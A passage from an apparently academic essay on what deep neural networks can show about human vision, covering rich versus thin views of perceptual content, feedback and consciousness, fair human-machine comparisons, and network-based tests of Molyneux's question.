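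The same standards apply to recognising objects. Deep networks have proved that a general learning procedure can learn to recognise a chair from pixels, which gives Buckner an answer to anyone who thought it impossible. His larger claim, that human minds abstract in this way, requires brains and networks to share a mechanism. There is some evidence for this at a coarse level. Both seem to transform an image in stages until the categories can be separated, and the early results on visual areas V4 and IT are consistent with this, though Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's are not. The evidence is mostly against him on which features define a category. A network's category for cats may depend far more on fur and sofas than a person's does. I would keep Buckner's general idea as a hypothesis about people and drop any assumption that we can learn the contents of human categories by examining a trained network.

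Networks can also suggest explanations of human vision to test. People are worse at recognising upside-down faces than other upside-down things, even when they are experts on those other things. Galit Yovel and colleagues found that when networks are trained equally on faces and birds, inversion impairs their recognition of both about equally. They propose that birdwatchers are simply more expert at faces than at birds. Most psychologists read the data differently, but researchers can test the proposal. If it is right, the networks will have helped explain why people find upside-down faces especially hard to recognise.

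### Swapping one mystery for another

Some people object that a deep network can't explain vision because nobody understands the network either. Even AlexNet, which is small by current standards, has about 60 million weights.

*Perception Science in the Age of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) grants that copying a behaviour is not the same as understanding it, but argues that a network is much easier to study than a brain. A scientist can record from only a few of an animal's cells, more or less at random, but can inspect every unit in a network. Wichmann and Geirhos were less optimistic in 2023, judging that the available methods, such as finding the image that most excites a unit or highlighting the pixels behind a decision, did not adequately explain what networks had learned.

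In 2025 Linsley and colleagues still described the strategies of the most accurate networks as often inscrutable. Researchers can examine every unit in a network, but they remain far from understanding what the network does.

An explanation doesn't have to cover every weight in a network. Biologists can explain why polar bears are white without tracing the history of each gene, because they know what the bears were selected for. Researchers likewise know what a network had to learn, what pictures it learned from and how its layers connect, and they can change any of these and retrain it. Storrs and colleagues learned something about where human mistakes might come from by comparing training with and without labels, which didn't require decoding any units.

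How much the objection matters therefore depends on what the network is meant to show. It has no force against a proof that something is possible, since a machine that nobody understands can still do what people said no machine could. It has more force against a claim that the network and the brain share a mechanism, especially a detailed one, because we can't compare two sets of steps if we know neither. Wichmann and Geirhos allow that models of an organ as complicated as the brain may have to be complicated too. Gloss perception seemed to need a complicated model until Morimoto and colleagues tried a tiny network. Nobody yet knows how many other parts of vision such small networks could model if researchers trained them to make the same mistakes as people.

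## Whether what a network computes is what a person experiences

Even if a deep network and a human brain classified an image as a dog by the same steps, it would be unclear whether being a dog is part of how the animal looks to people or something they conclude from how it looks. Siegel and Byrne (2015) take opposite sides in *Rich or Thin?*. Both accept that people see colours, textures, shapes, positions and movement. Byrne defends the thin view, that visual experience presents nothing else. Siegel defends the rich view, that it can also present kinds of thing, causes and emotions, so an animal can look like a dog in the same sense that it looks brown.

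Both sides agree that the animal on the lawn "looks like a dog", so ordinary English doesn't settle the matter. Byrne suggests asking which mistakes count as illusions. Suppose the animal turns out to be a furry robot. On the thin view, you saw its shape and colour correctly, and only your belief that it was a dog was wrong. On the rich view, your experience may have been wrong too.

### The contrast argument

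Siegel argues from the way experience changes when people learn. A forest can look different to someone who has learned to recognise pine trees, although the trees haven't changed. Similarly, a person who had never met a dog might at first see one more four-legged animal among the goats and foxes, and a year later pick out dogs at a glance. Helton, in *Recent Issues in High-Level Perception*, sets out the argument in steps, which for dogs would go like this:

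1. Looking at a dog feels different before and after the learning.
2. The best explanation is that the person now represents the animal as a dog and didn't before.
3. This representation is a visual experience and not, for example, a thought.
4. So the person sees the animal as a dog.

Critics of the second step say that learning changes what people attend to. Someone who knows dogs may immediately attend to the muzzle and tail, which alone could make the animal look different. Siegel answers that people attend to things or to their properties, and that we still have to ask which properties the experience presents. Other defenders of the rich view describe cases in which attention seems to stay the same. In one of Helton's examples, a person trains as a high jumper, and the bar comes to look jumpable even if she stares at its exact centre both before and after training. The case is plausible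 but imaginary, and a real jumper's attention might shift in ways she couldn't notice.

Critics of the third step say that people see a shape and instantly judge that it is a dog. Supporters of the rich view point out that a good hologram of a dog still looks like a dog to people who know it is a hologram. Helton doubts that this persistence shows the impression is not a thought, because superstitions also persist in people who know better. The speed of the impression doesn't show this either, since many thoughts are fast and effortless.

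Byrne's own reply is harder to answer. He grants that things may look different after learning, but thinks the learner has come to see a complex combination of shape and size, which he calls a gestalt. For example, a rock could have the teacup gestalt by chance, and a badly broken teacup could lack it. He also mentions greebles, invented figures that psychologists use to study recognition. Greebles may well look different to people who have learned to recognise them, yet a greeble is just a figure with certain parts in a certain arrangement. So learning can change how things look without adding anything to the thin list.

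Experiments on adaptation depend less on introspection. After people stare at something, the next thing they see tends to look different in the opposite way, so a stretched shape, for example, makes the next shape look squashed. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) describes a 2010 study in which people stared for four seconds at a stretched or squashed letter T, or at a face with its features stretched or squashed in the same way. When the stimuli were upside down, the effect carried over almost completely between faces and letters, and only 8% of it was specific to faces, compared with 55% when they were upright. Turning a face upside down doesn't change its parts, so Block takes this as evidence that vision represents upright faces as faces.

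Byrne answers such results by saying that "face" has a thin sense in which a stone bust has a face. Helton raises a different doubt, that thoughts may adapt too. Someone who has read through a list of mansions may think "what small houses!" about medium-sized houses. But those houses would presumably seem small wherever they appeared on the page, whereas some adaptation is tied to one part of the retina. In 2013, Martin Rolfs and colleagues found such adaptation for the impression that one ball has knocked another into motion. A similar result for dogs would be good evidence that recognising them is visual, though Byrne could still say that only the response to a dog's shape had adapted.

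### What a single pass adds

Most networks that classify photographs, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, are feedforward, which means that no later layer feeds back into an earlier one. Such a network goes from pixels to the label "dog" in one pass, without drawing inferences or using a language.

This removes one reason for holding the thin view. The networks show that a process much more like vision than like reasoning can group dogs together, even though dogs vary greatly in shape, size and colour. Someone might have thought that only a reasoning mind could do this, and so that recognising a dog must come after seeing it. People also recognise scenes quickly. McClelland (2021), in *Seeing the forest for the trees*, cites a 2009 study in which people could identify a forest with 75% accuracy after seeing it for 30 milliseconds, and a river after 67 milliseconds, before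 another image replaced it. McClelland takes this speed as strong evidence, though not proof, that the process is perceptual.

But the networks also support Byrne. Siegel objected that a shape pattern loose enough to fit every pine tree would fit other things too. A network that separates dogs from foxes in ordinary photographs shows that some pattern in the image fits most dogs and little else. The pattern may be very complicated, and may include the look of fur and sofas, but it is made up of properties on the thin list. The network would also classify a realistic enough robot as a dog, so its success doesn't show whether it detects dogs or only the look of a dog.

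A bigger problem is that a network can extract almost anything in one pass. Jerry Fodor thought that the visual system delivers basic categories such as dog, but not narrower ones such as French poodle. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a network trained on them identifies a poodle as directly as a teapot. People can often tell at a glance that a necklace is expensive, but Block thinks they judge this rather than see it, according to Jacob Beck's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An engineer could probably train a network to pick out expensive necklaces too. Networks can also sort random static into arbitrary categories, and nobody supposes that people see those. So we can't use a network's ability to extract a category in one pass to determine whether people see that category or infer it.

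McClelland sets two conditions for a property to figure in perceptual experience. The state that represents it must be perceptual, and there must be something it is like to be in that state. The networks show at most that a state representing dogs could meet the first condition. Siegel draws the same distinction when she says that psychologists define the parts of the visual system by what they do, whereas experience is a matter of what it is like. If some part of the visual system represented dogs unconsciously, the rich view could still be false.

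### Block's border between seeing and thinking

Block holds that people perceive things beyond the thin list, including faces, causes and approximate numbers. To explain why these are cases of perception rather than thought, he proposes that perception, unlike thought, is by nature nonpropositional, nonconceptual and iconic.

On Block's account, perception is nonpropositional because it lacks the logical structure that reasoning needs. A person can think that an animal is not a dog, or that it is either a dog or a fox, but can't see it as either-a-dog-or-a-fox. Concepts are the elements of such thoughts, so perception is also nonconceptual. Block's main evidence comes from babies. If a red object goes behind a screen and a green one comes out, babies younger than about eleven months generally show no surprise, though they do if the shape changes. Yet they will look straight at a red disc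 on a green background. Block concludes that they see the colours without applying colour concepts. If that is right, a creature might also have a perceptual category for dogs without the concept of a dog.

Berger and Rosenthal disagree in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*. They think we perceive colours and shapes through sensory qualities alone, but that seeing a dog as a dog also requires the same concept we use when we think about dogs. On their view, a network that does no thinking would lack part of what it takes to see a dog as a dog.

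The third feature Block attributes to perception is that it is iconic, meaning that differences in the representation mirror differences in what it represents. A mercury thermometer works this way, since a higher column stands for a higher temperature. Words don't, since "red" and "orange" are no more alike as words than "red" and "blue", even though the colors are.

Categories seem to be an exception. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, points out that it sounds wrong to call one thing "facier" than another, and being a dog doesn't seem to come in degrees either. He suggests that Block could drop the talk of degrees and require only that the representations form a space that mirrors relations among the things, with dogs near wolves and far from teapots. But some categories, such as being an object at all, have no obvious neighbours. Beck adds in his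 review that concepts can also have a similarity structure, so having one can't distinguish perception. Another possibility is a mixed format, which Gross compares to a weather map with the word "HUMID" printed beside Houston, where the map is iconic and the word isn't.

Block's case rests on psychology and neuroscience, and Gross's on philosophical argument and studies of people. Neither draws on deep networks, so whether a network's internal codes fit the description is a separate question. The five-pixel network suggests that some do. Its sum for each pair of pixels rises with the number lit, so degrees in the code mirror degrees in the image, while its final output of 1 or 0 seems more like a word. But if we allow grey pixels, two neighbours at 0.9 produce a final output of 0.8, and nothing inside the network settles whether this means that the row is an A to degree 0.8 or that it is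 probably an A. Gross raises the same question about speech sounds, noting that a state's strength might reflect confidence rather than how much of a property something has.

Large networks are similar. Their middle layers usually respond to gradual changes in an image with gradual changes in activity, and the strength of a category unit in the last layer can be read either way. So they fit Block's account well up to the point where Gross doubts that it applies to people. They also have no equivalents of "not", "all" and "some". Lopes considered this a serious failing, but on Block's view perception should lack them too.

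Fitting the description doesn't make a state perceptual, though. Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, describes the long-tailed hummingbird, which often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar. To time its visits, it has to combine how fast a flower refills with how long ago it was last emptied. Beck argues that the bird can do this with graded, iconic states alone, and that these can't be perceptions because the flower is out of sight. He proposes instead that perceptual states are those that depend on continuing stimulation of the senses, which is why people can think about dogs in the dark but can't see them. An image classifier meets that condition too, since it does nothing without an image. But a thermometer also meets it, because its reading depends on the current temperature, and neither Block's criterion nor Beck's is a test for experience.

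### Whether the first pass is unconscious

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory implies that feedforward networks leave out the conscious part of seeing. When light reaches the eye, signals sweep forward through the brain's visual areas, and later areas then send signals back to earlier ones. According to the theory, the forward sweep is unconscious, and experience begins only with this feedback, which is called recurrent processing. As Chandaria and colleagues explain, the theory predicts that a purely feedforward network will remain unconscious, however capable it becomes. A network that detects dogs in one pass would correspond to something that happens in people before they experience the dog.

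Some of the evidence comes from backward masking, in which experimenters flash a picture and quickly replace it with another. The first picture can become invisible and still affect people. Berger and Rosenthal cite a 2014 experiment in which an unseen colour influenced people's response to a visible one only when the two matched in surface colour. Lamme proposes that the mask arrives too late to stop the forward sweep from the first picture, but in time to disrupt the feedback.

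Blindsight is the other main source of evidence. Some people with damage to the early visual area V1 say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When experimenters press them to guess, they can still do better than chance at tasks such as saying where a light flashed. Some signals reach later visual areas by routes that bypass V1, but those areas can no longer exchange signals with V1 normally.

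Both findings fit the theory, but neither isolates the effect of feedback. The damage in blindsight also cuts off most of the normal forward signal, and a mask may weaken processing in several ways. The philosopher Ian Phillips, whose objection Block reports, also doubts that the perception in such cases is unconscious. He thinks people either have a faint experience they are reluctant to report, or don't perceive the thing at all.

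In 2014 Molly Potter and colleagues showed people series of six or twelve pictures, some for only 13 milliseconds each, with every picture masking the one before. People did better than chance at saying whether a series had included, for example, a bear catching a fish. Potter's team argued that feedback from higher areas had no time to act. If they were right and people consciously saw the bear, a forward sweep is enough for experience and Lamme's theory is wrong. But people may have detected the bear without consciously seeing it, in which case the experiment provides no evidence about whether bears figure in experience.

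Block doubts that the time was so short. A picture may leave the screen after 13 milliseconds, but the brain can keep processing it while the next one appears. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* reports that feedback can reach a neighbouring brain area in as little as 10 milliseconds. When other researchers used masks made of lines and edges, people no longer succeeded at the two shortest exposures. So even the claim that people sometimes recognise things in a single forward sweep is now less secure.

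### When recognition needs feedback

Recognizing an object in plain view probably depends mostly on a single feedforward pass. *Beyond core object recognition* describes several kinds of evidence for this, but adds that recognizing objects partly hidden behind others seems to take more than one pass. Masking also harms recognition more when the picture is harder, as we would expect if recognizing hard pictures depends on feedback. *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* reports that feedback connections also help artificial networks recognize partly hidden objects.

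In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues looked for pictures that monkeys and people could recognise but feedforward networks could not, and found hundreds. Recordings from the monkeys' IT, a late visual area, showed that the information needed to identify the object appeared about 30 milliseconds later for these pictures than for ones the networks could recognise. The networks also predicted this later activity poorly.

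Newer work gives feedback a larger role. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* notes that every forward connection in this part of the visual system has at least one backward or sideways counterpart. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) presents evidence that the visual areas leading to IT encode a picture dynamically. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) uses masking and an illusion of tilt to argue that feedback dominates at the centre of vision, which people usually use to identify things.

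These studies show that feedback helps people recognise difficult things. Lamme claims that people need feedback to experience anything, even a dog in full view on an empty lawn, and a study of recognition can't establish that. Chandaria and colleagues note that feedback is everywhere in the brain, including in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness, so defenders of the theory also have to say which feedback matters. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes one version that singles out loops within perceptual systems, which help resolve ambiguities and keep what we see stable.

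Feedback is also hard to detect from performance. Suppose a network passes a picture through one layer and feeds the result back into that layer twice. Three copies of the layer in a row would give the same answer without feedback. Similarly, Kar and colleagues found that very deep feedforward networks predicted late activity in IT better than shallower ones did. If Lamme is right, two systems could therefore recognise the same dogs and make the same mistakes even though only one had experiences. Integrated information theory has the same consequence, because it assigns no experience to a purely feedforward system.

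Other theories of consciousness require more than feedback. According to global workspace theory, a state becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including memory, reasoning and speech. A classifier has no such systems, even with feedback. On this theory, the category "dog" would naturally be part of a person's conscious experience, since the category is what these systems most often need, but it would be hard to say whether the person saw it or thought it.

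Higher-order theories say that a state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. Rosenthal defends such a theory and accepts that sensory qualities can occur unconsciously. He and Berger identify sensory qualities by the differences they allow a creature to detect. By that standard, a network might have something like sensory qualities without any experience.

Block rejects both of these theories, partly because of experiments by Michael Pitts and colleagues. People watched a ring of small discs for a slight dimming while lines in the middle of the screen occasionally formed a square. The experimenters asked about the squares only after 240 trials, and about half the people had noticed them. Workspace theorists associate consciousness with widespread brain activity that starts about 270 milliseconds after a picture appears, but the activity that best distinguished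 people who had noticed the squares from those who hadn't came earlier. This fits Lamme's theory better, though a workspace theorist could reply that people who remembered the squares must have had some access to them at the time.

### The same picture, seen differently

A trained feedforward network always responds to the same picture in the same way, whereas a person can suddenly see something new in a picture. One black-and-white photograph looks like scattered blotches until the viewer makes out a Dalmatian sniffing the ground. In *Appearance-Profile Fixation and Twin-Earth Arguments against High-Levelism*, Başoğlu (2026) appeals to similar two-tone pictures of faces and to figures that can be seen in either of two ways. He argues that, on the rich view's own account of these images, the experience of a kind can change while the coarse pattern of low-level features does not.

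A defender of the thin view can reply that the viewer of the Dalmatian now sees a different shape. The blotches have become the outline of a back and four legs, and outlines are on the thin list. To advance the debate, researchers would have to hold the visible shape fixed as well. Başoğlu imagines a tree expert who learns that plastic replicas have replaced all the pines, and who gradually comes to see them as fakes. We could imagine the same case with dogs replaced by perfect robots. Byrne would predict that the robots would look exactly as the dogs did, because he thinks this sort of knowledge doesn't affect processing within the visual system.

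He would find the thin view hard to defend if activity in the visual areas changed once people had learned what the robots were, provided the change came too early to reflect a judgement and the responses to shape, colour and attention stayed the same. He says he will give up the view if some of the visual system's outputs turn out to be rich. For the result to be about experience, the new activity would also have to accompany consciously seeing the robots and disappear when a mask hid them.

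A 2005 experiment that Block describes hints that the response to a face, unlike the response to tilt, requires awareness. Bright moving patches shown to one eye kept people from noticing what was in front of the other. People still adapted to a tilted pattern they hadn't noticed, but not to a particular face. But Helton cites a 2010 study in which people adapted to some properties beyond the thin list in things they hadn't consciously seen, so the link between response and awareness may not be general.

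If no such activity turned up, Siegel could keep the rich view, since she denies that the visual system's outputs are all there is to experience. Evidence against her would have to come from people's reports of how things look. People with associative agnosia can group the parts of a scene normally, or nearly so, but can't recognise what they are looking at. If someone lost the ability to recognise dogs in this way and said that dogs looked just as they had before, that would count against the rich view. Tim Bayne has argued that such patients' experience does change, and that this supports the rich view. But a patient whose grouping is only nearly normal may also have lost some perception of the dog's shape, which could change how the dog looks on either view.

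## How philosophers and network researchers could test a claim together

Byrne has said what finding would make him give up the thin view, so researchers know what to look for. In many disputes about deep learning and perception, nobody has said what finding would change their mind. Philosophers can help by separating the senses of a question, so that nobody takes an experiment on one sense to answer another. They can also say before the experiment which results would count against which view.

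Network researchers can run experiments that nobody could run on a person, such as training a network in a world without corners. They decide everything a network encounters from its first training example onwards, and they can switch off or replace any of its internal states to see what changes. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, count this among the advantages of networks for studying how brains combine the senses.

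In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), researchers raised newborn chicks and machines in the same visual environments, then tested how well each recognised a familiar object from new angles. Most of the chicks succeeded, and the machines did much worse. Both had seen the same kinds of thing, so richer visual experience can't explain the chicks' advantage. The chicks also behaved alike, while machines with identical designs developed very different patterns of recognition, so one trained network is a poor basis for a general claim.

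Millière thinks the two fields need each other. Deep networks have overcome limits of the older networks that philosophers used to argue about, so they bear directly on long-standing debates about cognition. Researchers who compare networks with people also face problems of method that philosophers and cognitive scientists could help to solve, such as what makes a comparison fair.

### Fair comparisons

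Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, offer a checklist:

1. Isolate the difference between the two systems that is supposed to matter.
2. Test both systems under conditions that are as similar as possible.
3. Distinguish a mechanism that is enough for a task from one that the task requires.
4. Check whether the finding holds for other tasks and other pictures.
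5. Resist the habit of treating the human way of doing something as the only way.

In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer say what was in them. Recognition dropped suddenly, and they called the size of the drop the "recognition gap". If 90% of people recognise one fragment and only 20% recognise a slightly smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The gap averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machine vision systems on the same fragments. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the machines lacked.

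But the experimenters had chosen the fragments by finding the exact point at which human recognition fails, and there was no reason for a machine's to fail at the same point. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network's responses instead, keeping the crop it recognised best at each step. On the original photographs, the network's gap was 0.99, which shows that it also has a sudden limit, at different fragments. This doesn't show that the network is more sensitive than people, because its gap is a difference in the probability it gave to the right answer, while the human gap is a difference in how many people were right.

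Sanjana Srivastava and colleagues had done the reverse in a 2019 study, showing people fragments that a machine had selected, and people had the small gap. Human vision would then lack something critical for recognition by the reasoning of the 2016 study, which is absurd. Buckner warned in 2019 against such human-centred interpretations and recommended that researchers learn from comparative psychologists, who have long compared people with other animals. Researchers should check that people would pass the equivalent test before they count a failure against a machine.

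The psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes performance, which is what a system does in a particular test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Two systems with the same competence can perform differently because, for example, one has less memory or sees the picture for less time. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it was right 99.95% of the time. When they changed the width or colour of the lines, its accuracy fell almost to chance. The network probably wasn't doing what people do, but Firestone's distinction is a reason not to conclude that it had no grasp of closed shapes.

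Good performance can also mislead. Funke and colleagues gave the same task to a network that could use only small patches of the picture, so it could not follow an outline all the way round. The network still scored close to 90%, apparently by looking for the loose ends of short lines.

The third point on the checklist affects the debate about feedback. In 2018 Junkyung Kim and colleagues found that small feedforward networks had difficulty learning whether two shapes were the same, and suggested that the task probably needs feedback. Funke and colleagues then trained a deeper feedforward network to do the task well with 28,000 examples, compared with the earlier team's million. So the task doesn't require feedback, though people may still use it.

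### Molyneux's two questions

In 1688 William Molyneux, a Dublin politician, asked Locke to imagine a man born blind who has learned to tell a cube from a globe by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which by sight alone? Molyneux and Locke thought he couldn't. Berkeley agreed, because he held that the shapes we see and the shapes we feel are different ideas, which we learn to connect through experience. Leibniz thought the man could succeed.

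Matthen and Cohen, in *Molyneux's Question about Perceptual Knowledge*, point out that Molyneux put the question in two ways. In a letter of 1688, which Locke never answered, he asked whether the man could "know which is the Globe and which the Cube". When he wrote again about five years later, he asked only whether the man could "distinguish, and tell" them apart. Locke printed the later version, and most research since then has been about matching what someone sees with what they have felt.

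If a newly sighted woman sees something round and correctly matches it with the globes she has handled, the match isn't enough for her to know that it is a globe, because an egg pointing straight at her would look round too. A sighted person who needed to be sure would walk round the object or turn it. The woman already has ways of checking shapes by touch, such as rotating a thing in her hands to feel whether it comes to a point. Would she realise that she could check shapes by sight in a similar way, by moving her head?

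Matthen and Cohen doubt that her skill with touch would give her this. Each method of checking rules out the mistakes typical of its own sense, and handling an object doesn't correct for the angle from which she saw it. She could learn by touch that the thing is a globe, but she still wouldn't know it by sight. The visual methods may come with being able to see, or people may have to learn them. Matthen and Cohen think only experiments can settle which is true.

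### Five patients and seventy-two chicks

Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues published the best-known test of the matching question in 2011. Their five patients, aged 8 to 17, had been blind from birth because of cataracts or cloudy corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes. Within two days of the operation on the first eye, the researchers gave each patient a block from a children's set, then offered a choice between that block and a different one.

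| Sample block | Choice between two blocks | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Felt | Felt | 98% |
| Seen | Seen | 92% |
| Felt | Seen | 58% |

Guessing would give 50%. Three of the patients later took the felt-to-seen test again with new blocks and did much better, without any training. Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no, but that people quickly learn the connection between touch and sight.

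The 92% was meant to show that the patients could see the blocks well enough, but Schwenkler (2012) objects that they may not have seen them as solid shapes. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains his criticism by pointing out that someone could match two views of a block by a simple feature such as the number of lines. In Firestone's terms, the patients might have had the competence to connect sight with touch but performed badly because they got too little information about shape from sight. Schwenkler has suggested letting patients move around the objects, which would give them better information about depth.

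Green's *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* collects evidence that strengthens this worry. In a 2015 study, eleven people who had recently gained sight could find the odd one out among objects that differed in colour, size or flat shape, but did no better than chance when the objects differed in solid shape. In another study, newly sighted people counted the shaded part of a ball as a separate object.

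People who have always been able to see seem to connect sight and touch at a late stage of processing. In a 2007 experiment by Simon Lacey and colleagues, people were worse at recognising objects that had been turned round since they studied them, but only when they used the same sense both times. This suggests that the two senses share a representation of shape that doesn't depend on viewpoint. Newly sighted people may be unable to form such a representation from sight, and Green concludes that they can't tell us much about how sight and touch connect in everyone else. Newly sighted people's sense of touch may also differ. Blindfolded sighted people identify a triangle by touch faster when it rests on its base, while people blind from birth are equally fast whichever way it points.

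Matthen and Cohen suspect that the patients' eyes and brains just needed a few days to start working properly, which has nothing to do with Molyneux's question. They suggest checking when patients begin to match shapes. If this happens after a fixed number of days, the cause is probably development, and if the timing depends on how much they have seen, the cause is probably learning. They think the 2011 results already point to development, but the data are weak support for this, since two of the three patients took the second test within a week and the other took it more than four months later.

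A success would also be hard to interpret. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* notes that a patient might get the right answer by reasoning, and that shapes simple enough to see with weak eyesight are also easy to reason about. Esref Armagan, a painter who has been blind since birth, can draw cubes in perspective, partly because sighted people have told him how distant things look. If he gained sight, he might pick out the cube by looking for corners, even if its shape didn't look familiar.

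Animals can't have heard about perspective. *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024) describes an experiment on chicks that were hatched in complete darkness and kept there for a day with either smooth cubes or cubes with bolts sticking out of the sides. The researchers then put each chick in a lit arena with one cube of each kind behind a mesh. Young chicks tend to approach what they have grown used to. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached a cube. Those used to smooth cubes spent 61% of their choosing time near the smooth one, compared with 45% for those used to bumpy cubes.

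This is good evidence that a brain can connect touch with sight before it has had a chance to learn the connection. Chicks hatch with working eyes, so the experiment also avoids the main problem with the patients. But all the objects were cubes, and the chicks may have inherited a link between feeling bumps and seeing them that wouldn't help them recognize a globe. The result also doesn't show that people have inherited anything similar.

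### Why training on pairs doesn't help

Engineers have built many networks that connect sight and touch, and *Learning to Identify Object Instances by Touch* (2019) mentions Molyneux's problem. Its network learns to associate pictures of objects with readings from touching them. It needs examples in which the picture and the reading come from the same object, which Molyneux's man has never had. Locke and Berkeley would have predicted the network's success, since they thought people learn the connection by seeing and touching the same things.

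More data of the same kind doesn't change this. *TouchScale* (2026) provides 500 hours of recordings of human vision and touch. A network trained on it predicted touch in a different collection better than one trained on an earlier dataset, scoring 0.181 rather than 0.134 on one measure of contact. The paper calls this prediction "zero-shot" because the network had no training on the second collection. But the network had already learned from hours of sight and touch together, so this is not a test of Molyneux's question.

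*Let Robots Feel Your Touch* (2026) aligns visual and tactile representations as part of its method. If the two then match, the method has worked, but this isn't a discovery about the senses.

Such networks could still help researchers study how few pairs are enough. Held's patients improved within days of ordinary life. If a network already trained on each sense separately could connect them after a few pairs, that would make it easier to understand how people might learn the connection so fast.

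### A test with two separate networks

A fairer test would keep the senses apart until the end. For example, a team could train one network on films of objects from many angles and another on readings from a robot hand in the dark, such as the pressure on each fingertip and the angle of each joint. The networks would learn from different objects, without labels or captions, because the people who write these can both see and feel, so their words could link the two senses. The team would then give each network sixty new shapes and measure how much its internal states differ between each pair. Finally, it would match the two sets of differences by unsupervised alignment, the method that Kawakita and colleagues used for colours.

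A cube and a globe would not be enough. With two objects, each map contains a single distance, and both ways of pairing them fit equally well. Even three shapes can go wrong. Suppose the third is a cube with rounded corners, and the networks give these distances:

| Pair of shapes | Touch network | Sight network |
|---|---|---|
| Cube and rounded cube | 2 | 4 |
| Rounded cube and globe | 4 | 2 |
| Cube and globe | 5 | 5 |

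The touch network's states for the rounded cube are close to its states for the cube, perhaps because of the flat faces, while the sight network's are close to its states for the globe, perhaps because of the outline. If we pair each shape with itself, the squared differences add up to 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. If we swap the cube and the globe, they add up to 0, a perfect fit, so the method would misidentify the cube as the globe.

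All the shapes should be about the same size, as Molyneux specified for his cube and globe, or the networks could match on size alone. The touch data shouldn't be images, like those from the sensor in *Connecting Touch and Vision via Cross-Modal Prediction* (2019), because a match might then reflect what the two kinds of image have in common. The team should choose the layers and the measure of distance in advance, compare the results with those of untrained networks, and repeat the experiment with many pairs of networks. It should also check that each network can recognise the new shapes within its own sense.

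Philosophers would have to state their predictions before seeing the results. Someone who thinks that only joint experience of sight and touch could supply the information needed to match them should predict a score near chance, which is one in sixty. Leibniz's supporters, who think the geometry common to both senses is enough, should predict a much higher score. Supporters of the convergence hypothesis that Gröger and colleagues tested should also predict a much higher score, and they should expect larger networks to match better than small ones.

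If most of the shapes match correctly, that would show that each sense alone can provide enough information about the relations among shapes to pair them with the other sense's shapes. A newly sighted person might still be unable to use that information. The researchers had complete maps from both senses when they matched the shapes, whereas Molyneux's man has only one new object to look at and no map of visible shapes yet.

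A match also wouldn't show whether sight and touch share a concept of a cube. The philosopher Gareth Evans asked whether someone who sees a square and feels a square could reasonably doubt that they are the same shape. He noted that success in Molyneux's test wouldn't settle this, because seeing a square might call up the feel of one through a built-in association, and the person could still wonder why the two go together. Even Berkeley allowed that a visible square is better suited than a visible circle to stand for a square we can touch, because it has the right number of parts. So he could accept a structural match and still insist that the visual and tactile ideas are different.

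The result would tell us least about experience, and it might be a problem for structuralists. Seeing a cube is obviously unlike feeling one, so if the two maps of shape match closely in people as well, a shape's place among other shapes can't be all there is to either experience. Structuralists could again appeal to the complete set of relations, which includes colours for seen cubes and warmth for felt ones. Researchers already have some data on people. For *Large-scale multimodal fMRI dataset of visual and haptic 3D object category learning*, 25 people rated the similarity of unfamiliar objects by sight and another 25 by touch. Aligning those two sets of ratings would usefully supplement the test, although people who grew up seeing may have learned to feel shapes partly in visual terms.

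How to interpret a failure depends on which step fails. If one of the networks can't recognise the shapes within its own sense, the test doesn't bear on Molyneux's question, for the reason Schwenkler gave about the patients. If both can, but the maps don't match, then learning to recognise shapes by sight and by touch doesn't automatically produce the same structure. That would count against convergence, at least for networks of this size and training. It wouldn't prove that the information is missing, since another way of training might bring it out, or the search might have failed to find the best match. People might also succeed where the networks fail, because they can count corners and think about what they are seeing.

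The networks might instead match only roughly, with rounded shapes paired with rounded ones and angular with angular. That would be enough to distinguish Molyneux's cube from his globe, but not Held's blocks, which often differed only in how their parts were arranged. A consistent mistake, such as the swap in the table, would suggest that touch and sight emphasise different features, and researchers could check whether newly sighted people make it too.

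If the maps matched, the team could look for the reason by changing the networks' internal states. Held and colleagues suspected that their patients came to rely on simple features such as corners, edges and curves, so the team could suppress the states that encode corners in each network and repeat the alignment. If the match disappeared, the team would next test patients on pairs of shapes with equal numbers of corners.

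None of this addresses Molyneux's earlier question about knowledge, because neither network has to check anything. To check by sight, the sight network would need a camera it could move. Researchers could train a system to settle doubtful cases by touch, for instance by feeling the far side of an object. They could then give it the camera and show it something that might be a globe or an egg seen from the end. If it moved the camera to the side without further training, a way of checking would have carried over from touch to sight. Whether the system then knew anything would depend on what knowledge is, which philosophers disagree about.

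As of late 2026, the closest published test of this kind seems to be one on sight and language. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) matched networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text, using only the similarities within each network. The matches were better than chance, though matching large sets remains unsolved. Sight and touch would make a cleaner test than sight and language, because much of what people write describes what they have seen.

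### Headlines and borrowed words

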